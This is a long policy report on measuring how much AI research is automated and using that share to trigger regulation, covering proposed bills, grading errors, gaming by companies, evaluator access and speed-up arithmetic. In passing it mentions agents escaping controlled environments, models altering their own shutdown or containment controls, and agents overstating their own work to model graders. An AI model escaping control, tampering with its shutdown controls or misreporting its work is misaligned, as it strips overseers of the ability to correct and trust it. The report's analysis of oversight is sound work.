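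The comparison of experiments is another definition of the automation share. If a developer spends 300 units of computing on experiments that AI designed and 100 on experiments that people designed, the share is 75%. Unlike the share of code, this measure would clearly separate Alder, where people design the experiments, from Birch, where agents do. But someone would still have to decide who designed an experiment when a researcher supplied the question and an agent supplied everything else. A single very large experiment could also change the share substantially.

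A threshold could also be out of date by the time it is published. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. If CAISI took a year to consult and draft, the leading developer could already have passed a threshold that seemed distant at the start. IFP raises the problem in general terms when it asks how long policymakers would have to respond if progress stays exponential.

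### Powers to block a model

Some proposals would bind developers without measuring how much research AI does. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes one such proposal, Anthropic's draft federal bill. The bill would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only if the model posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

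A developer could automate all of its research without meeting that condition. The draft would also bar every other department and official from suspending a model's development or internal use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a third bill on catastrophic risks.

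Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than his company's draft in an essay on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators embedded in each company. He also wants a waiting period before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. This is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, but the wait would be the same whatever share of a company's research AI did.

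Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI said the outline would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Bullock agreed with many of the ideas but doubted that Anthropic would support them in practice, since the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted did not contain them.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future, so official approval could give companies credit for safety that they haven't earned. A trigger based on the share of research done by AI partly avoids this problem, because a regulator can find out how much of the research AI is doing without predicting what a model might do. But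 the regulator would face much of the same problem in deciding at what share research becomes unsafe.

### Bans on AI that improves itself

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and Western countries, issued a statement in Beijing listing red lines for AI. One of them ruled out AI that copies or improves itself unless people explicitly approve the step and help with it, and building a new system of similar or greater ability counted as improvement. The statement had no legal force. This red line also didn't limit the share of the work done by AI, so a developer could let AI do nearly all of it as long as people approved it and took some part.

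In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, responded to an earlier plan of Amodei's by demanding a ban on self-improving AI, as quoted in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). He planned to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act later that month. According to a summary that Khanna shared with the broadcaster CNBC, described in Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

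The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier developer would report to it directly. Employees who disabled safeguards, activity logs or kill switches would face criminal penalties. Khanna said he based the bill on talks with safety organisations, including METR, rather than on what AI executives asked for.

How much such a ban would prohibit depends on the meaning of "recursively self-improve". AISI notes that people often use the term for full automation. On that reading, the ban wouldn't have affected Anthropic in August 2026, since Claude still worked under supervision. Birch might also fall outside the ban if one employee read the weekly summary and approved the agents' plans. If the term covers any model that helps to build a better one, every frontier developer is already doing what the bill would ban. A percentage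 threshold has its own problems, but it would put the line between these extremes.

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its Astra model (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*).

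The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. The pause uses the familiar threshold of training compute, and would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that number every year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any that they had not yet released. Alder and Birch would both have to stop, whatever share of their research was done by AI. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules.

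The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, and the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have published two different definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary of the bill, includes systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. The first definition could cover a model that only matches people at many kinds of office work. The Standard's account of the bill is closer to the second. Both definitions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity.

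The bill treats research automation as a dangerous capability. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the press release, he says it would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". According to The Standard, the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. A regulator might apply that restriction to the coding agents that every frontier developer now uses, or only to a system that could do all of the research itself.

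The penalties make this uncertainty serious. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from the industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". An engineer facing these penalties would want to know in advance exactly how much work she could give to an AI agent.

A ban that began only at full automation might also have no effect for years. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while METR, using a simple model, forecasts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If METR's forecast is right, the share could pass 50%, 75% and 90% without the ban imposing any duty. Supporters of using the automation share as a trigger want duties to begin at some point before full automation.

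### The missing percentage

None of these proposals includes a percentage at which a duty would begin, and no such figure appears to have entered public debate by the end of November 2026. The developers that publish automation metrics had not proposed one either when Bodkin and colleagues looked in October. The table shows what each main proposal would use instead.

| Proposal | What it would measure | When a duty or limit would begin | Who would check | Latest reported status |
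|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI paper | Extent of automation, with other indicators | No threshold | Embedded auditors | Recommendation, September 2026 |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Work done without human review, and models' research ability | No threshold; participation is voluntary | CAISI | Introduced in the House |
| AISI's planned standards | Not yet specified | Not yet specified; voluntary | Not yet specified | Drafts expected soon after November 2026 |
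| IFP's plan | Riskiest kinds of automated research | Thresholds that CAISI would set | CAISI | Recommendation |
| Amodei's outline | Whether a model is new and powerful | Before it helps build a successor | Embedded evaluators and outside testers | Essay, November 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Whether a model improves itself | When a model does so without approval | New agency and embedded auditors | Planned, September 2026 |
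| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training compute and dangerous capabilities | 10^25 operations for the pause | New federal department | In committee in both chambers |

*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress comes from its use of its own AI. That figure could easily be mistaken for the share of research done by AI, but AI could account for most of the speed-up while doing a much smaller part of the research. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards is also defined by a speed-up, and is reached when AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

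The proposals most likely omit a percentage because nobody yet has a good basis for choosing one. Even Anthropic's prototype index was just weeks old that autumn. Supporters of reporting want to gather evidence before they set limits, and supporters of a ban consider self-improving AI unacceptable at any speed, so neither group needs to decide whether mandatory supervision should begin at 40% or 70%.

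### The political position

The Trump administration opposes most of the binding options. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, but includes some national security measures. A June order set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, which ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes as voluntary.

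This position conflicts with Khanna's licences and with the federal approval that Sanders and Casar would require before deployment. An executive order cannot stop Congress from passing a licensing bill, but a president can veto one, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act has fewer obstacles because it has sponsors from both parties and imposes no mandates.

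Support for some kind of rule has grown in Congress. In September a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing incidents in which agents had escaped controlled environments. That month the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders–Casar bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several current employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher.

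The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona responded by calling for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence as the party's first priorities. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and could change their definitions.

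Industry leaders are divided. IFP lists Amodei and Clark of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, formerly of Google DeepMind, among those who have publicly said they would support managing the pace of AI development. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts.

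*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) collects the views of opponents who suspect the leading companies of writing rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply with such rules, and that Amodei's plan does nothing to keep the regulator honest. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has told developers to police themselves without a cartel. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that Amodei should not run Anthropic if he sincerely thinks the technology might wipe people out.

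The most common argument against binding limits is competition with China. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei himself says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Khanna and the sponsors of the superintelligence ban want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to hold others back. IFP thinks countries will need better technology for checking one another's compliance before they can rely on such agreements, and wants CAISI and industry to start building it now.

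## Why the share is hard to measure consistently

Even if lawmakers wrote a percentage into law and chose one definition of the automation share, it would still be unclear which developers the law covers. Two honest companies doing the same research could report different figures, and one company could arrive at different figures for the same week. Better methods can reduce some of these differences, but others arise because AI changes the total amount of research from which the share is calculated.

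### The denominator moves

Suppose a developer's staff work 1,000 hours a week, and AI agents take over tasks that used to fill 400 of those hours. The staff use the freed time for new work. Agents now do 40% of the old work but only 29% of the total, because the staff still work 1,000 hours and the total has grown to 1,400 hours' worth of work. If the agents also run 3,000 hours of experiments that nobody would have paid a person to do, their share rises to 77% (3,400 of 4,400), even though the staff have handed over no more of their work.

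Leaving out the extra experiments would be a mistake, because running far more experiments is one of the main ways automation could speed up research. But many of them may be worth little. Replying to METR's Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's coding figures, one commenter wrote that easier coding lets their team test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

Statisticians who track inflation have a similar problem, since shoppers keep changing what they buy. They price a fixed basket of goods, update the basket at intervals, and link the old series to the new one. A regulator could fix a list of research tasks typical of one year and ask what share of those AI now does. It could revise the list annually and have developers report on both the old and new lists when it changes. In the example, the fixed list gives 40% throughout. But AI research changes faster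 than shopping, and a list from early 2026 might miss much of what agents do by the end of the year. The best remedy is probably to require both figures and attach the threshold to only one.

### Graders make mistakes

Whoever decides whether AI led a task will sometimes get it wrong. A simple formula gives the effect on the reported share:

reported share = true share × rate of correct detection + (1 − true share) × rate of false detection

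The correct detection rate is the fraction of AI-led tasks that the grader labels as AI-led. The false detection rate is the fraction of all other tasks that the grader labels as AI-led.

Suppose AI leads 20% of the tasks at each of two companies, and both companies' graders recognise 85% of those tasks. One grader also wrongly counts 8% of the remaining tasks as AI-led, so its company reports a share of 23.4%. The other grader's false-detection rate is 3%, so its company reports 19.4%. A law with a 22% threshold would cover only the first company. Each extra percentage point in the false-detection rate adds 0.8 points to the reported share, because false detections can occur on the 80% of tasks that AI doesn't lead. Each extra point in the missed-detection rate subtracts only 0.2 points.

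A regulator that knew both error rates could correct for them. It would subtract the false-detection rate from the reported share, then divide the result by the difference between the two rates. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the invented rates above, Anthropic's reported 26% would correspond to a true share of about 23% for the first grader and 28% for the second.

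The error rates need to be measured more than once, because they depend on the work as well as on the grader. Anthropic's figure for February was below 1%, so if it graded that month's work in the same way, its false-detection rate for February can't have been much above 1%. By August, roughly 64% of the work was one level below "leads", where a grader is most likely to make a mistake. The same grader could therefore make more false detections in August than in February.

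Anthropic's use of its own models as graders also causes problems. No team of people could read all the records, so some automated grading is unavoidable. But a model may accept an agent's confident account of its own work without checking it, especially if both tend to miss the same errors. Replacing the grader with a newer model can also change the error rates, and therefore the reported share, even if the research hasn't changed. A developer could guard against this by running the old and new graders on the same records. It could also have people grade a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and publish the error rates they find.

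People aren't reliable graders either. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as negative. By the autumn, staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at only about twice the earlier rate. Both figures could be right, since a person can work 12 times faster on tasks that barely limit progress, but a law that relied on staff estimates would use the less certain figure.

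### Joint work and unequal tasks

There is no single correct way to divide the credit for a result that neither a researcher nor an AI agent would have reached alone. For example, a researcher wants to know why a model has become worse at long proofs. An agent proposes four explanations and tests them. The researcher notices that the third test used the wrong data, and the agent reruns it and finds the cause.

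How credit for shared tasks is split between AI and people can decide whether a law applies. At Cedar, the imaginary developer with 200 tasks in a week, AI led 50 and shared another 130 with people. If AI gets full credit for the tasks it led and half credit for the shared ones, Cedar's share is 57.5%. If it gets quarter credit for the shared ones, the share is about 41%. Instead of using a single blended figure, a law could require companies to report the number of tasks at each autonomy level, and could specify which levels count towards the threshold. The choice of levels would still be somewhat arbitrary, but it would be the same for every company.

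Tasks also differ greatly in size and importance. If agents make 90 one-hour fixes while people carry out ten 40-hour projects, AI's share is 90% by number of tasks but 18% by hours (90 of 490). Neither figure measures how much the work mattered. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is correct, weighting tasks by importance would lower AI's share.

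Weighting research by importance is difficult because researchers often learn which experiment mattered only months later, and a company that rated importance itself could adjust its ratings to stay below the threshold. It is safer for the company to set the weights before the results come in. A developer usually has to decide at the start how much computing or staff time to give a project, and that budget roughly reflects how important people thought the project was. Weighting by budget would still undervalue an idea that needed few resources but turned out to be brilliant.

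### Where AI research begins and ends

Chan and colleagues define AI research and development as the activities involved in developing and improving AI systems, including safety and security research. Much product engineering could count under that definition. For example, software that makes a model answer customers faster also makes experiments run faster.

Suppose AI leads 240 of a developer's 600 core research tasks, or 40%, and 60 of its 400 product engineering tasks, or 15%. Across both groups, AI leads 30% of the tasks. A 35% threshold would therefore cover the developer only if the law excluded product engineering. A workable rule might count any task that changes how the developer trains, tests or experiments on models, even if customers benefit too. Whatever the rule, a developer should have to apply it consistently across reports, or a reorganisation could lower its reported share.

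The same problem arises when a developer moves work to contractors. If a developer has 1,000 research tasks and AI leads 300 of them, AI's share is 30%. If the developer pays contractors to take over 200 of the AI-led tasks, the share drops to 12.5% (100 of 800). If it sends out 200 of the tasks led by people instead, the share rises to 37.5% (300 of 800), even though the research is the same. Counting all work done for the developer would remove the difference, but contractors would then have to keep the same records as the developer.

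Work done by other companies' models can also go uncounted. Anthropic's index measures the work that Claude performs, so it might not rise when a rival's model runs an experiment for an Anthropic researcher. This probably makes little difference at a company whose staff mostly use its own model, but it could matter a great deal at one whose researchers prefer a competitor's stronger model. A legal definition should therefore count work by any AI system.

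### Companies measure different things

In August 2026 agents supplied about 76% of total working hours in OpenAI's research organisation, and Claude led 26% of the work at Anthropic. These figures don't show which company had automated more of its research, because there is no formula for converting a share of hours worked into a share of work led.

According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic believes that any frontier developer could reproduce Anthropic's index using its own data and have a third party validate the result. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's on how AI performs in everyday work. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask companies about their methods, which could explain differences between their measurements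 but wouldn't remove them.

Even companies using the same scale could classify the same work differently. Suppose a researcher writes a two-page brief listing the comparisons she wants, then leaves an AI agent to work on it overnight. One company might treat the brief as a high-level request, so that AI led the task, while another might treat it as close direction, so that AI only collaborated. The companies' records will also differ. A grader will see much more of the human contribution from a team that discusses everything in writing than from one that talks in person.

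Exam boards deal with disagreement between markers by having them all mark the same scripts. A regulator could similarly require every developer's grader, human or AI, to grade the same few hundred task records before each report. The records would be stripped of commercial secrets, and a panel would have agreed on the correct level for each. The results would also provide the error rates needed for the correction formula. The regulator would have to withhold some of the records until the grading, because developers could otherwise train their graders on the answers.

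### How a company could game the share

All of these errors can occur even when a company wants an accurate figure. A company just above a threshold would prefer a lower figure, and could get one without changing how much of its research AI does.

A company can lower the measured share by splitting up tasks. If AI leads four of ten projects, its share is 40%. If the company divides each of the six projects that people led into five smaller tasks, AI leads four of 34, or about 12%. Cedar could cut its share of unreviewed changes from 30% to zero by having someone click "approve" on each of the 300 changes without reading them. It could also relabel an agent's research experiment as "product testing" or "maintenance", which would remove it from the calculation.

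The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the risk reports that developers write about themselves. He doesn't know how a law could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic already has a safety framework written for California's SB 53 and a separate policy of its own, which he describes as one submission for the law and another "for real".

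Splitting a project into pieces is the easiest trick to prevent. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing "contributions", which they define by purpose and effect, whatever their size. A contribution might be a new training recipe or a completed experiment and its conclusions, and it may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Five pieces of one project share a purpose, so they would still count as one contribution.

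Audits proposed by the same authors could also expose approvals given without reading the work. An independent auditor would pick a contribution and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Someone who had approved 300 changes unread would probably do badly. However, the method takes staff time, and it tests only what people understand when interviewed, so a researcher who expected an interview could read up on the work the night before.

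Relabelling is easier to catch if developers must account for all of their work, including work they don't count as research. A regulator could require the hours and computing in each category to add up to the company's total. Any work moved out of the research category would then have to appear in another, and the regulator could ask about a sudden jump in "maintenance" just before a report.

### Crossing a threshold between reports

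The share can also change faster than companies report it. An annual report could entirely miss a rise from 1% to 26% in six months, which is roughly how Claude's share changed at Anthropic. A quarterly report halfway through that rise would show 13.5% if the share grew by the same number of points each month, but only about 5% if it grew by a constant factor. In the second case, the share would cross a 10% threshold about five weeks after that report, and nobody outside the company would learn of it until the next report, nearly eight weeks later.

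A lower warning threshold would give regulators time to prepare. At this example's average rate of about four points a month, a share can rise by 17 points during a three-month reporting period and the further month spent compiling the figures. To get notice before any company passed 50%, a regulator would therefore need a warning threshold of about 33%. With a margin that wide, some companies would hit the warning level and then stay there for years.

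Developers can estimate the compute for a training run before they start it, which is why European law can require notice so early. They can't predict an automation share in the same way, because it depends on how well the next model works and how staff choose to use it. But they do know when they give researchers a new internal model, and a law could require a new measurement a few weeks after each of these releases. To stop a company from moving in and out of coverage with every small change, the law could keep the duty in force until the share had stayed below the threshold for two reports in a row.

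Anthropic has a voluntary threshold for a speed-up in its progress, and its public and private reports have already described that speed-up differently. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version the company called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

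On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The doubt about the threshold arose from a gap of a few hundredths, and the public didn't hear about it for nearly four months. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

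### Logs, samples and outside checks

Agents leave a much fuller record of their work than people do. Chan and colleagues point out that agents' logs and written reasoning make their work easier to audit, and that continuous monitoring is feasible for agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. An evaluator can therefore check the AI work in the numerator of an automation share more easily than the human work in the denominator. Logs also record little about supervision. They can show that a researcher opened a result at 9:14 and approved it at 9:15, but not whether she had discussed it with the agent's other users the day before.

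An evaluator can regrade a random sample of tasks instead of all of them. If the true share is 20%, an estimate from 400 tasks will usually fall within four percentage points of it, and an estimate from 1,600 within two. Telling a company at 20% from one at 22% therefore takes well over a thousand tasks. At 15 minutes each, 1,600 tasks would take one person ten working weeks. The evaluator must also draw the sample from a complete list of tasks, since a company that chose the sample could pick tasks that favor it.

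The records in such a sample would reveal a lot about how a developer trains its models. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals would help the public follow the trend, but they couldn't serve as a trigger, because a regulator needs to know which company has crossed the threshold.

Embedded evaluators could do this checking without taking the records off the developer's premises. They could draw their own samples, read the surrounding discussion and ask the researcher what she did. Whether they can do so depends on the access developers give them.

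### What evaluators have been able to see

In his September essay, Amodei called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed the practices it claimed to follow. Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators this access.

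Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator might hesitate to report that a business partner had crossed a legal threshold.

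In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

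Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company, because banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people could check an automation share by sampling, which is a much smaller job than auditing a whole laboratory, but only if their other work left them time.

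*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the speed-up at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They estimated from benchmark scores that the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR did not get a precise figure even with good access, and a regulator would have had to choose among the methods to say whether Anthropic was above or below a threshold of two.

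For that study, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public. McCandlish conceded that its many redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe how they affected its findings. METR also judged that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have learned this from the public report alone.

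OpenAI has been more restrictive. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher for a pilot in July and August. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

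On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on what each assessment needs.

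The agreements also limit what the public will learn. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This rule would hinder anyone measuring an automation share, because often the only evidence of how closely a person supervised an agent is that person's own account.

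In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge because the access is "nothing like employee level". The engagements are short, assessors can talk to only some of the staff, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised it publicly.

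None of the four assessments covers what share of OpenAI's research is done by AI. Slack messages were among the main records used for Anthropic's index, and the assessors have no access to OpenAI's, so they couldn't produce a comparable figure even if OpenAI asked them to.

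## Whether a high share signals danger

Even a perfectly measured automation share would make a poor trigger if it could rise without the danger rising too. The case for using it rests on four premises:

1. The more of the research AI does, the faster AI progresses.
2. Faster progress outruns safety research and the institutions that have to respond.
3. The more of the research AI does, the fewer people are in a position to notice its faults.
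4. The share rises early enough to give warning before serious harm.

The argument needs the fourth premise, but not all of the others. The trigger makes sense if automation speeds up research to a dangerous pace, even if people still notice every fault. It also makes sense if people stop noticing faults, because the research can then be dangerous even at its present speed. The GovAI paper uses both lines of reasoning, arguing that automated research could overcome what usually slows progress, that the resulting risks could arrive faster than society can adapt, and that people might have little or no oversight of the work.

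### How much speed a given share brings

Suppose a research project used to take people 100 days. AI takes over work that filled 80 of those days and does it ten times as fast, so that part now takes eight days. The other 20 days of work take as long as before. The project now lasts 28 days, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, generalises this calculation. Call the original working time 1, the fraction of it that AI takes over *s*, and the number of times faster AI does that part *k*. People still need 1 − s for their part, and AI needs s/k for its own. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

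speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does its part in almost no time, s/k approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − s), a limit set by the work left to people.

| Share of original working time automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Limit if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

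A threshold in the middle of the range is therefore a poor indicator of pace. On this formula, a company that has just crossed 50% has at most doubled its speed, however good its AI is. Going from 40% to 60% raises the maximum speedup from about 1.7 times to 2.5 times, while going from 97% to 99% raises it from about 33 times to 100 times. The last few percent matter so much because each remaining hour of human work is by then a large part of the total time.

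The last few percentage points matter much less if AI is only moderately fast. With AI ten times as fast as people, going from 95% to 99% raises the speed-up from 6.9 to 9.2, and full automation raises it only to 10. A company whose AI does all the work at twice human speed has a speed-up of 2, while one whose AI does 80% of the work at ten times human speed has a speed-up of about 3.6. A regulator who knows only the share can't tell which company has the larger speed-up.

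Measurement errors also do the most harm when the share is high. If a grader fails to recognise 3% of the work AI does, a true share of 99% is measured as about 96%. This lowers the calculated limit on the speed-up from 100 times to 25. If the true share were 50%, the same grader would measure 48.5%, and the limit would hardly change.

In this formula, *s* is a share of the time people used to spend on a fixed list of tasks, and none of the published figures measures that. Anthropic's 26% is the share of work that Claude led, and treating it as *s* gives a speed-up of at most 1.35. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as a year ago, and attributes most of the increase to AI. Its estimate is probably higher because AI also saves time on work it doesn't lead. If the 26% goes ten times as fast, the 64% or so on which Claude collaborates goes 1.7 times as fast, and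 the rest goes no faster, the overall speed-up is about 2. Judging the gain in speed by the share of work AI leads could therefore give too low a figure, though using the share of lines it writes could give one that is far too high.

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law describes how quickly a fixed list of tasks gets done. Experiments need chips as well as people to plan them, and the law leaves out the supply of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. If 30 of a project's 100 days are spent waiting for experiments that only more chips could shorten, AI that did all of the staff's work instantly would make the project only 3.3 times as fast.

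Better researchers, human or artificial, can get more out of the same chips by choosing their experiments well, but nobody knows how much more. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing in AI research was inconclusive.

The formula also ignores diminishing returns. A developer that tests ideas four times as fast won't improve its models four times as fast if good ideas are getting harder to find. And some parts of the work can only be improved so far. If software already runs at half the maximum speed the hardware allows, AI can at most double its speed.

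New kinds of work can make progress faster or slower than the formula predicts. Agents can speed it up by running useful extra experiments. But researchers may also find that further progress depends on something AI can't yet do, in which case the human part of the work grows again.

### Whether progress can feed on itself

The formula holds the share and the speed of AI fixed, but a better model can raise both, which can speed up work on the next model. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask when this feedback loop becomes strong enough for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added researchers or chips.

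If a developer doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it needs half as much computing to build a model of a given ability. On past evidence, that doubling adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The better model then helps with research. Algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that doubling efficiency again takes another doubling of research effort. Their condition for the loop to sustain itself is that the 4.5-point gain is worth at least that second doubling of effort, or about 15% more research productivity per point.

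The economists roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point, compounded. The economists think the engineers' answer was very likely too high, which would put the true figure lower still. They also expect the figure to rise as models improve. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

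In a METR (2026) research note, two of the nine authors list several bottlenecks that might end an acceleration early, including data and computing. They don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

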